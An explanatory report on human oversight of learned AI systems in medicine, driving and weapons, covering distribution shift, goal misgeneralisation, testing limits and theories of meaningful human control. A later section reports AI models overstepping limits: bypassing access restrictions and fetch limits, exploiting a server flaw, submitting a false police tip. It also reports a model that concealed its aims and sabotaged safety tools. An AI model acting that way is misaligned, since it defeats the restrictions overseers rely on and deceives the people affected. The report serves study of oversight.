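# Human oversight of generalising AI systems in safety-critical domains

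## Background: AI that generalises and the people who oversee it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch an AI system at work and can step in before it does harm. Oversight matters most where a mistake can kill, as in medicine, driving and war, and it is hardest when the system meets a situation its developers did not prepare it for. A tool that reads head scans is an ordinary example.

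In November 2025 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a program that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. When it finds signs of a bleed, it sends an alert to the hospital's worklist so a radiologist can read that scan sooner. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* explains that speed matters because a bleed can grow early on and prompt surgery can save the patient's life. The manufacturer tested the program on 294 scans from three American institutions, made on GE, Siemens and Toshiba machines, and it caught 87% of the bleeds. The clearance covers patients aged 22 and over.

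Suppose a hospital buys a scanner from a fourth maker, whose images are a little grainier, or an emergency doctor runs the program on a boy of fifteen. The program will most likely return an answer anyway, since such software computes a score for any image in the right format. If it misses a bleed, it sends no alert, the scan waits its ordinary turn, and the screen looks the same as it would after a healthy scan. The FDA's summary lists the makes of scanner used for the test images but not for the training images, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether the program was trained on images from the new scanner's make. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that AI tools in radiology tend to do worse with new scanners, hospitals and patient groups, though the drop is sometimes small.

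### Training and generalisation

The program's developers trained it to recognise a bleed instead of writing down what one looks like. In the most common method of training, developers collect examples, pair each with the right answer, and have a computer adjust the program until its answers match. In March 2026 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, a tool for detecting strokes on brain scans (FDA, 2026). Its training examples were more than 200,000 CT studies that radiologists had labelled.

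The program inside such a tool is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training the computer feeds in a scan, the network turns the brightness of the pixels into a score, and the computer compares that score with the radiologist's label. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and goes on to more scans. Written out, training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average error over the $n$ examples small:

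$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a scan, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's score, and $\ell$ a measure of how far apart the score and the label are. Every term in the sum comes from a training example, so the sum does not include next week's patient or scans from the hospital's new scanner.

People still choose some things by hand, such as how high the score must be before the tool raises an alert. Annalise Enterprise has ten such settings. On scans with thin slices, the tool caught 89.2% of the strokes at its most sensitive setting and wrongly flagged about 16% of the scans without one. At its strictest setting, it caught 84.5% and wrongly flagged about 7%. A hospital can therefore choose how many false alarms to accept, but it can't choose which patterns in the image raise the score, and nobody else chose them either.

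Generalisation is a trained system's behaviour, whether good or bad, on inputs or tasks that were not in its training data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate the good kind with a spam filter, which learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam and then sorts emails that no one has marked. The purpose of training is to produce a system that can handle new inputs. No two patients produce the same scan, so a program that worked only on the 200,000 scans in its collection would be useless for new patients.

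The difficulty has the same origin. The weights learned from the collected scans produce a score for a child's skull, or for a patient with a metal clip from an earlier operation, as readily as for next week's patient. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Some kinds are harder to anticipate than others. A single input unlike the training data is an unfamiliar input ("out-of-distribution" in the technical literature).

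A system can generalise without continuing to learn after its release. The European Commission notes that some AI systems adapt in use and others do not. A network whose weights stay fixed can start to perform poorly because the world around it has changed. Training does not always depend on labels from people either. In reinforcement learning, which developers use for robot arms and some functions of self-driving cars, the system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The designers choose the reward, and the system learns by itself which behaviour earns it.

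### Written rules and learned behaviour

A railway device that applies the brakes whenever a train passes a red signal, by comparison, follows a rule that engineers wrote down. An inspector can read the rule, ask whether it is the right one, and check that the device follows it. If something unusual happens, such as a signal lamp failing, the inspector can look up what the device will do, even if that turns out to be wrong.

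Requirements engineers, who study how to state what a system must do, have a compact way to put this. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) sets it out with three letters: $D$ for assumptions about the surroundings, $S$ for the specification of what the machine does, and $R$ for what people want to be true once the machine is running. A sound design satisfies

$$D, S \models R$$

which means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, then people get what they wanted. For the railway device, $R$ might be that no train enters an occupied stretch of track, $S$ the braking rule, and $D$ the assumption that the rails are not too slippery to stop on. Each of the three is on paper, and someone can dispute each of them separately.

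For the head-scan tool, $R$ is easy to state: patients with a bleed should get attention sooner. But $S$ amounts to a table of weights that no inspector can read as a rule, and much of $D$ is implicit in the training data. If nearly all the training scans came from adults, the tool depends on the patient being an adult, whether or not this is documented. Its makers did document this dependency, but there may be others they don't know about.

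Aviation regulators saw the problem early, probably because their approval process relies so heavily on written requirements. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) argued that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data would carry over adequately to unseen data in operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives a longer list of challenges, including ensuring the absence of unintended behaviour and coping with the limits of human comprehension. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) calls the older, requirement-driven certification framework unsuitable for systems built from data. EASA (2026) now treats the data and the learning process as inseparable from the model's behaviour, so an inspector has to examine all three.

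The contrast between conventional and learned systems is easy to overstate, because large conventional programs also contain faults that nobody foresaw, and their assumptions about their surroundings can fail. Learned systems can also be tested, and the 294 scans were a real test. But testers of a conventional program can check a written rule that covers all cases, while testers of a learned system have no such rule and must infer from a sample of cases how it will behave in the rest.

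The distinction between written and learned behaviour also differs from the legal definition of AI. EU law excludes software that runs only on rules defined by people, but the European Commission's guidelines count as AI the early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge as rules that an inspector can read. The problem with unfamiliar inputs described here arises in systems that learn from data.

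### Oversight, control and limits on use

A use of AI, such as steering a car, is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure people.

Human oversight is deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that "deliberate" means an organisation has to name the people, train them and give them the task. Their worked example is another bleeding detector for head scans, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. Oversight can therefore act on different timescales. A radiologist who overrides a wrong result helps one patient that day, while a committee that restricts the tool to certain groups of patients affects all later patients.

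Human control is people's ability to determine or change what a system does before harm occurs. A test driver who is warned half a second before a collision is overseeing the self-driving car but does not control it, because there is no time to brake. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Philosophers and lawyers have built theories of what makes control meaningful, but the simpler distinction between watching a system and being able to change what it does is already useful.

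People can control a system directly, by intervening while it operates, or indirectly, by shaping its behaviour beforehand through design, testing and limits on use. The most important of those limits is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is approved to work. The term comes from driving, and the definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. An approval might let a driverless taxi operate only on certain streets of one city, in daylight and without snow. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also uses the domain to guide which training data developers should collect.

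An operational design domain helps only as far as someone can tell whether the system is inside it. A hospital can check a patient's age before it runs the scan. But the approved use of Annalise Enterprise also excludes strokes in the brainstem and several other types, and a doctor often cannot know which type of stroke a patient has had until someone has read the images. The stated conditions are also usually broader than the training data, so a 23-year-old patient scanned on an unusual machine may meet every written condition and still have images unlike those used to train the network.

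Both head-scan tools are decision-support systems, which make recommendations while a person formally decides. For instance, the program moves a scan up the list, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. The FDA requires this division in its clearances. Radiologists who receive an alert from the bleeding tool must still view the full images, and doctors may not take the absence of an alert from the stroke tool as proof that there is no stroke. But how much the person really decides depends on whether they form their own judgement.

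### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe their role in relation to a loop in which a system senses its surroundings, decides and acts, but they use the terms inconsistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate origins. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. A worker who labels scans for a developer may therefore count as a human in the loop, even though they do this work years before the system is used on a patient and have no control over how it is used.

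The weapons usage is the clearest, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises it from the US military's own directive. Put generally:

- A person is **in the loop** when they approve each action, as when a weapon fires only at targets that an operator has selected.
- A person is **on the loop** when they watch and can stop the system, as when an operator monitors a weapon that chooses its own targets and can halt the attack.
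- People are **out of the loop** when no person acts once the system is running, as when a weapon selects and attacks targets after activation with no further intervention.

The first two differ in whether the machine acts when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the operator is asleep or briefly inattentive, a machine that waits for approval stops, while one that allows a few seconds for a veto carries on. The two arrangements could still look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposal and a single button under it.

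A single machine can put people in several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route and out of the loop for emergency braking, although someone may have adjusted beforehand how readily the brakes engage, which is indirect control. Oversight of the head-scan tool is divided in much the same way. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, but the tool sends the alert, or fails to, without anyone's approval, and that is the step where a missed bleed causes a delay.

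Even for a single weapon, whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first sent to sea in 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile with no human input. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, points out that a sea-skimming missile leaves two or three seconds, too little for a person to approve each shot. The crew is out of the loop for the shot but still controls when the gun may fire, because a person switches it on and can switch it off. American policy allows this. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can satisfy that by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

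Civil systems are moving in the same direction. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, along with related amendments that cover vehicles with no traditional driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That same month EASA (2026) published draft aviation guidance that extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent. In September 2026 EASA told aviation authorities that placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and that the role has to be workable, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

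### What control requires and what regulators should put first

To control a system that generalises, a person or an institution would need some idea of how it will behave in situations that no one has tested, and a way to notice when such a situation has arisen. Someone has to catch errors even when the output looks the same as always, and they need enough time to act and a safe action to take. Whoever is accountable for the oversight also needs evidence that it works, beyond a chart of who is supposed to be watching. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a radiologist who would recognise a bleed immediately cannot help the patient while the scan is still at the bottom of the queue.

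The other question is which uses regulators should regulate first, since they have too few experts to examine every system closely. EASA's principle is that assurance effort should grow with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the system, so an aviation tool may need no qualification of its own if someone independently checks every output. This principle is sensible within one industry, but it does not show how a government should rank a hospital tool that sometimes fails to prioritise an urgent scan against a fleet of driverless taxis, or either of them against a weapon that few outsiders will ever be allowed to inspect.

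## Why behaviour outside the training data is hard to predict

A hospital that buys the head-scan tool knows how it performed on 294 past scans and wants to know how it will perform on next year's patients. The past results are a good guide only if the new patients resemble the earlier ones in the features that affect the network's score, and usually nobody knows which features those are.

### How the world can differ from the training data

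Statisticians describe a collection of examples by its joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives how often each input $x$ (a scan) occurs together with each outcome $y$ (a bleed or no bleed). In a distribution shift, this differs between training and use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an outcome given the input. There are three cases, depending on which factor has changed, and each calls for a different response.

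In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. The new scanner's images are grainier, but a good radiologist would still diagnose a bleed from them, even if the network does not.

In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome, $P(y)$, changes, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. At its most sensitive setting, the stroke tool Annalise Enterprise catches 89.2% of strokes and wrongly flags about 16% of other scans. In a specialist unit with 200 strokes per 1,000 scans, it would flag about 178 strokes and 128 other scans, so more than half of its alerts would be right. In an emergency department with 20 strokes per 1,000 scans, it would flag about 18 strokes and 157 other scans, so only about one alert in ten would be right. The tool is equally good at recognising strokes in both places, but a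 doctor who moves from one to the other should interpret the same alert very differently.

In a concept shift, the relation $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input now means something else. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a hypothetical military system that ranks possible targets by patterns from earlier conflicts. The system gives a high score to a site that closely matches past hostile activity, but after developers collected the data, the same pattern came to mark a civilian supply operation. This is probably the most dangerous of the three cases for an overseer, because the input looks entirely familiar. A runtime monitor that searches for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it, and only someone with recent knowledge of the area could catch the mistake.

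Real shifts usually combine several changes. A hospital in another country may have different scanners, patients and diagnostic habits. Shifts can also be slow. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a surveillance tool that flags only sharp departures from normal, so a gradual change in how people move or communicate never triggers an alert, even when it would worry an experienced analyst.

### Many rules fit the same examples

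Many different settings of a network's weights can do well on the training examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method, known as inductive biases, and partly on luck, such as the random values the weights start from. More testing on the same kind of data cannot tell the two apart, because they behave the same way on it.

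In a toy example, Stadelmann and colleagues fit a curve through eleven slightly inaccurate points taken from the parabola $y = x^2$. The fitted curve stays near the parabola where the points are close together, but drifts away between two points that are far apart. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing up and down wildly in the same gap. The fitted curve still gives a value everywhere in the gap, and that value looks no different from the reliable ones.

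Networks often learn the wrong rule through shortcut learning, in which they rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. Suppose a network is trained to detect bleeds on scans from one hospital. Ambulance crews brought in most of the patients with bleeds, and had fitted them with neck braces that show at the edge of the scan. Detecting braces would greatly reduce the network's training error. The network would also do well on test scans from the same hospital, but it would miss the bleed in an elderly man who walked in without a brace a day after a fall at home.

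Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to favour such stand-ins when they are simpler than the intended target or bring reward more often. In one experiment, they trained an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, and report that it went for the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this an error, because the researchers had unintentionally left open whether colour or shape mattered. The network's inductive biases determined which one the agent followed.

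### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An AI system that takes actions can fail in a new setting because its skills break down or because it competently pursues an unintended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the first failure capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward matched the intended goal, but going right and getting the coin had earned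 the same reward in training, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

Both failures can occur in the same system. Shah and colleagues studied an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could discover by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it efficiently around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, although it could observe them. The stuck agent did little damage. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad partner scored far below zero.

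Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that a system's behaviour can be viewed as carrying out some task well. They do not claim that the system contains a representation of the goal or desires anything. Identifying the goal still takes work. An agent that always runs right in CoinRun might have learned to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour the first explanation. They were studying a small game after the agent had failed. Identifying the learned goal of a car or a weapon before it fails is much harder.

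Goal misgeneralisation also means that more capable systems will not necessarily fail less. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans using two learned parts. One predicts the result of each action, and the other estimates how good that result would be. Better predictions should make the system less clumsy in new settings. But if its estimates of what is good are biased, better predictions also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. A person watching would find this failure harder to notice than clumsiness. The CoinRun agent, for example, looks like a competent player until it misses the coin.

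### How far broader training helps

The same experiments also give evidence that varied training can prevent these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and randomising more levels helped further.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward themselves. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after they had destroyed every monster. By destroying the monsters, the agents had caused a distribution shift themselves. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents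 trained on the full 200 steps.

Models sometimes generalise even when nobody has deliberately varied their examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

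These results show that broad training helps, but it matters what varies. CoinRun's levels already varied endlessly in layout, which is why the agent's running and jumping carried over so well, but the coin's position stayed fixed. In a related maze game, the researchers gradually enlarged the corner area in which they placed the reward, a piece of cheese. The agent performed better when the cheese was elsewhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large. Langosco and colleagues list a varied training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent with narrow training tends to memorise moves and fail when the level changes. Broad training therefore makes incompetence less likely fairly reliably, but whether it makes the wrong goal less likely depends on whether it includes cases that separate the intended goal from its stand-ins. The researchers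 could supply those cases because they had built the problem themselves, whereas a carmaker may not find out which cases were missing until after a crash.

### Errors that look senseless to people

People who supervise others can roughly predict where mistakes will occur. A tired radiologist is more likely to miss a faint bleed than an obvious one, so a colleague double-checks the faint ones. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that this intuition fails with learned systems, because a case that is easy for a person may be hard for the machine.

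One example is a question put to a language model. A surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son. What is the surgeon to the boy? The question states that the surgeon is the father, but the model replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. The well-known version of the riddle does play on that assumption, and it appears all over the web. In text that resembles it, "mother" is by far the most likely answer, and the altered wording was not enough to outweigh that pattern.

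One riddle doesn't give an error rate, and a developer can correct a model's answer to any particular riddle once someone has reported it. The explanation is also incomplete for current models, because it treats a model as producing the most likely output given its training examples and leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers also use on many models. The practical point still holds. Stadelmann and colleagues accept that a system may do better than people on average, but argue that its remaining errors will fall in different places from people's. A supervisor who checks only the cases that seem difficult will then miss some of the worst errors. They recommend that someone able to reach their own judgement verify the results, and that operators learn how such systems work so that odd errors surprise them less. They support this training with hypothetical military cases rather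 than an experiment.

### General-purpose models

A head-scan tool does one job with one kind of input. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude, learns from an enormous range of text, and users then give it tasks that no developer listed in advance, so it is hard even to say what counts as an unfamiliar input. Each part of a task may be ordinary, such as a web form, a login page or a request for data, while the combination is new. A model that can operate software can also take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers.

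Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several failures of this sort. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used one form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access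 for its internal evaluations.

When a restriction blocked the model, it found another route to the data instead of stopping. Its skill with software had carried over to the new situation, but its compliance with limits had not. That looks like goal misgeneralisation, but the comparison with CoinRun may not hold, because the CoinRun researchers knew that the reward was right. If Claude's training rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them, the reward was faulty, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. The distinction matters because a faulty reward needs correcting, while goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training situations.

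Other recent results fit either reading. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that it had trained on real coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to conceal its aims, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. A developer who had checked only its coding would have had little reason to expect this. Such failures can also be intermittent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that another model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, someone who ran the test only five times would have about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

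### What testing can prove

If nobody can work out from the weights how a system will behave, the alternative is to run it many times and count the failures, which requires agreement on what counts as a failure. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour, and that this limits what testing can achieve. The problem is smaller for road deaths, because nobody disputes that a death is a failure.

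Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. So after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

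Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the safer a car becomes, the harder it is to demonstrate how safe it is.

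Larger fleets accumulate mileage faster, and companies have since built up crash records on real roads. The statistical argument was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the paper overlooks two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman calls the paper dated because researchers have since explored other threats to the conclusion that autonomous vehicles are acceptably safe. Those threats further weaken the case for relying on mileage.

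One difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of individual images. Inspecting one large item can take 30 images, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%. For cars, independence is doubtful because every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a junction that causes an error in one will probably cause errors in the others. And when a developer retrains the network, the earlier miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

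A more basic limit concerns where the miles come from. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, noted that the result holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$p = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of miles driven in condition $c$, such as dry daylight or snow, and $p_c$ is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose one in every thousand of the 275 million miles was driven in snow. That gives 275,000 miles in snow without a death, and the same rule then allows a death rate in snow of up to 3 in 275,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human average. A city that gets snow for a quarter of the year could not rely on the overall figure. If the test cars never drive in snow, more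 miles in other conditions put no upper limit on the death rate in snow.

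## What a person needs in order to control an AI system

A hospital that uses an AI tool to read scans in untested conditions relies on a radiologist to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose she is on the night shift at the hospital whose new scanner produces grainy images, working through the scans in the order the tool has set and signing every diagnosis. The tool misses a bleed, and that scan waits behind eleven others. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and engineers have given several accounts of what control requires, and these accounts differ on whether anyone is in control of what happens to the patient.

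### Responding to reasons and answering for the result

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give it a philosophical basis, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to go into the street and help an injured stranger, but his phobia stops him from acting on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions for the whole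 process.

They call one condition tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For the scan tool, the reason is that patients with a bleed should get help sooner. For the factual part, they adapt two conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the patient had a bleed, the tool would raise an alert, and if the patient had none, it would not. Both have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have never arisen.

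Their example is a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bleed detector that relies on neck braces has the same defect. A test score cannot show whether a system meets the condition, because the condition also covers cases outside the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will be perfect and suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but don't propose a figure.

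The reasons can belong to designers or legislators rather than the operator, so a driverless car should follow traffic law and may ignore its passenger's peculiar reading of it. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control in this sense.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely when the crash happens but whose responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice to drink.

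The same person needs to understand both the system's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could easily arise in a hospital. A manufacturer's engineers might know that they had few grainy scans to train a diagnostic tool on, and expect a radiologist to check everything. The radiologist might accept responsibility for her diagnoses but believe that the tool works on any scanner. Each would be acting reasonably, but neither would have both kinds of understanding. Safety engineers know this pattern well. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse people, organisations and machines as one control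 structure, partly because harm can occur while every component behaves as intended.

On this account, the tool's handling of the patient with the missed bleed was outside human control if the tool detects something other than bleeds, or if nobody both knew about the scanner problem and felt answerable for it. Whether the radiologist could have done anything that night matters little, which makes the account hard to use when planning a night shift. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the account into properties that engineers can design for. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A hospital breaks that rule if it holds the radiologist responsible for a scan she has had no time to open.

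### Four conditions for the person on duty

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the person. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what someone needs in order to do that reliably. Their answer has four parts:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
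- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, so the person has to want to reduce the risk.

They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

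The radiologist meets these conditions well for a scan she has opened, because she has the image in front of her and can write a diagnosis that contradicts the tool. She could also open the twelfth scan on the list at any moment, so she has the causal power, but she has no sign that she should. If the hospital's software put the list back in the tool's order whenever she moved a scan, even that power would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work.

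Self-control and intentions depend heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which can be so uneventful that any normal person's mind will wander. They also describe a manager who has to guard against unfair hiring while picking only the best candidates, two duties that can conflict. The radiologist has a similar conflict if she must both check the tool and meet a target for scans per hour. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Making her accountable could help, since people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report every time she overrides the tool, she may let a doubtful result stand.

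The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern perceptions rather than performance, but they suggest that an organisation that keeps people in their posts without real options may also weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

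The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the patient's case. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the radiologist was not an effective overseer of the twelfth scan, whatever other people knew. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the tool could still have been under human control despite her ignorance if a safety officer had known its limits and confined it to work it could do. Writers on weapons are divided in the same way. Some require an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and others think a commander's careful planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control does not require someone on the spot, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding.

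### Who can act, and when

Some of the disagreement is about words. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the event or for policy and governance work, which detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. In their terms, the radiologist exercises control when she reads a scan before the diagnosis goes out, and her department exercises oversight when it audits last month's missed bleeds. They argue that preventive oversight ultimately needs control. The audit, for example, protects future patients only if it leads someone to change how the tool works or how staff use it.

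Manheim and Homewood draw the distinction between oversight and control from control theory and from management research, in which a company's board oversees and its managers control. Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act all use "human oversight" to include stepping in while a system runs. These three sources start from a role that an employer or a law gives to someone, who may need to both oversee and control. If oversight is an activity and control an ability, the audit and the live reading are both oversight, but they differ in how much control they give and how soon. Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary is partly a management decision. For example, a factory can describe its quality inspector as overseeing an automated line or as part of a single system with a human in the loop. They worry that vague terms will end up in law. A hospital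 might then meet a requirement for human oversight with a yearly audit, even when only a check at the time could have helped the patient.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied how American defence and transport authorities interpreted human control between 2012 and 2018. They divide control into direct and indirect kinds. Direct control can be remote. California, for example, required remote operators to monitor driverless cars and take over if needed. Indirect control includes deciding in advance how a system should behave when a crash is unavoidable, which regulators had barely begun to address. The defence department asked for both kinds in its policy, while the transport authorities increasingly relied on design and treated the human driver as a temporary backup.

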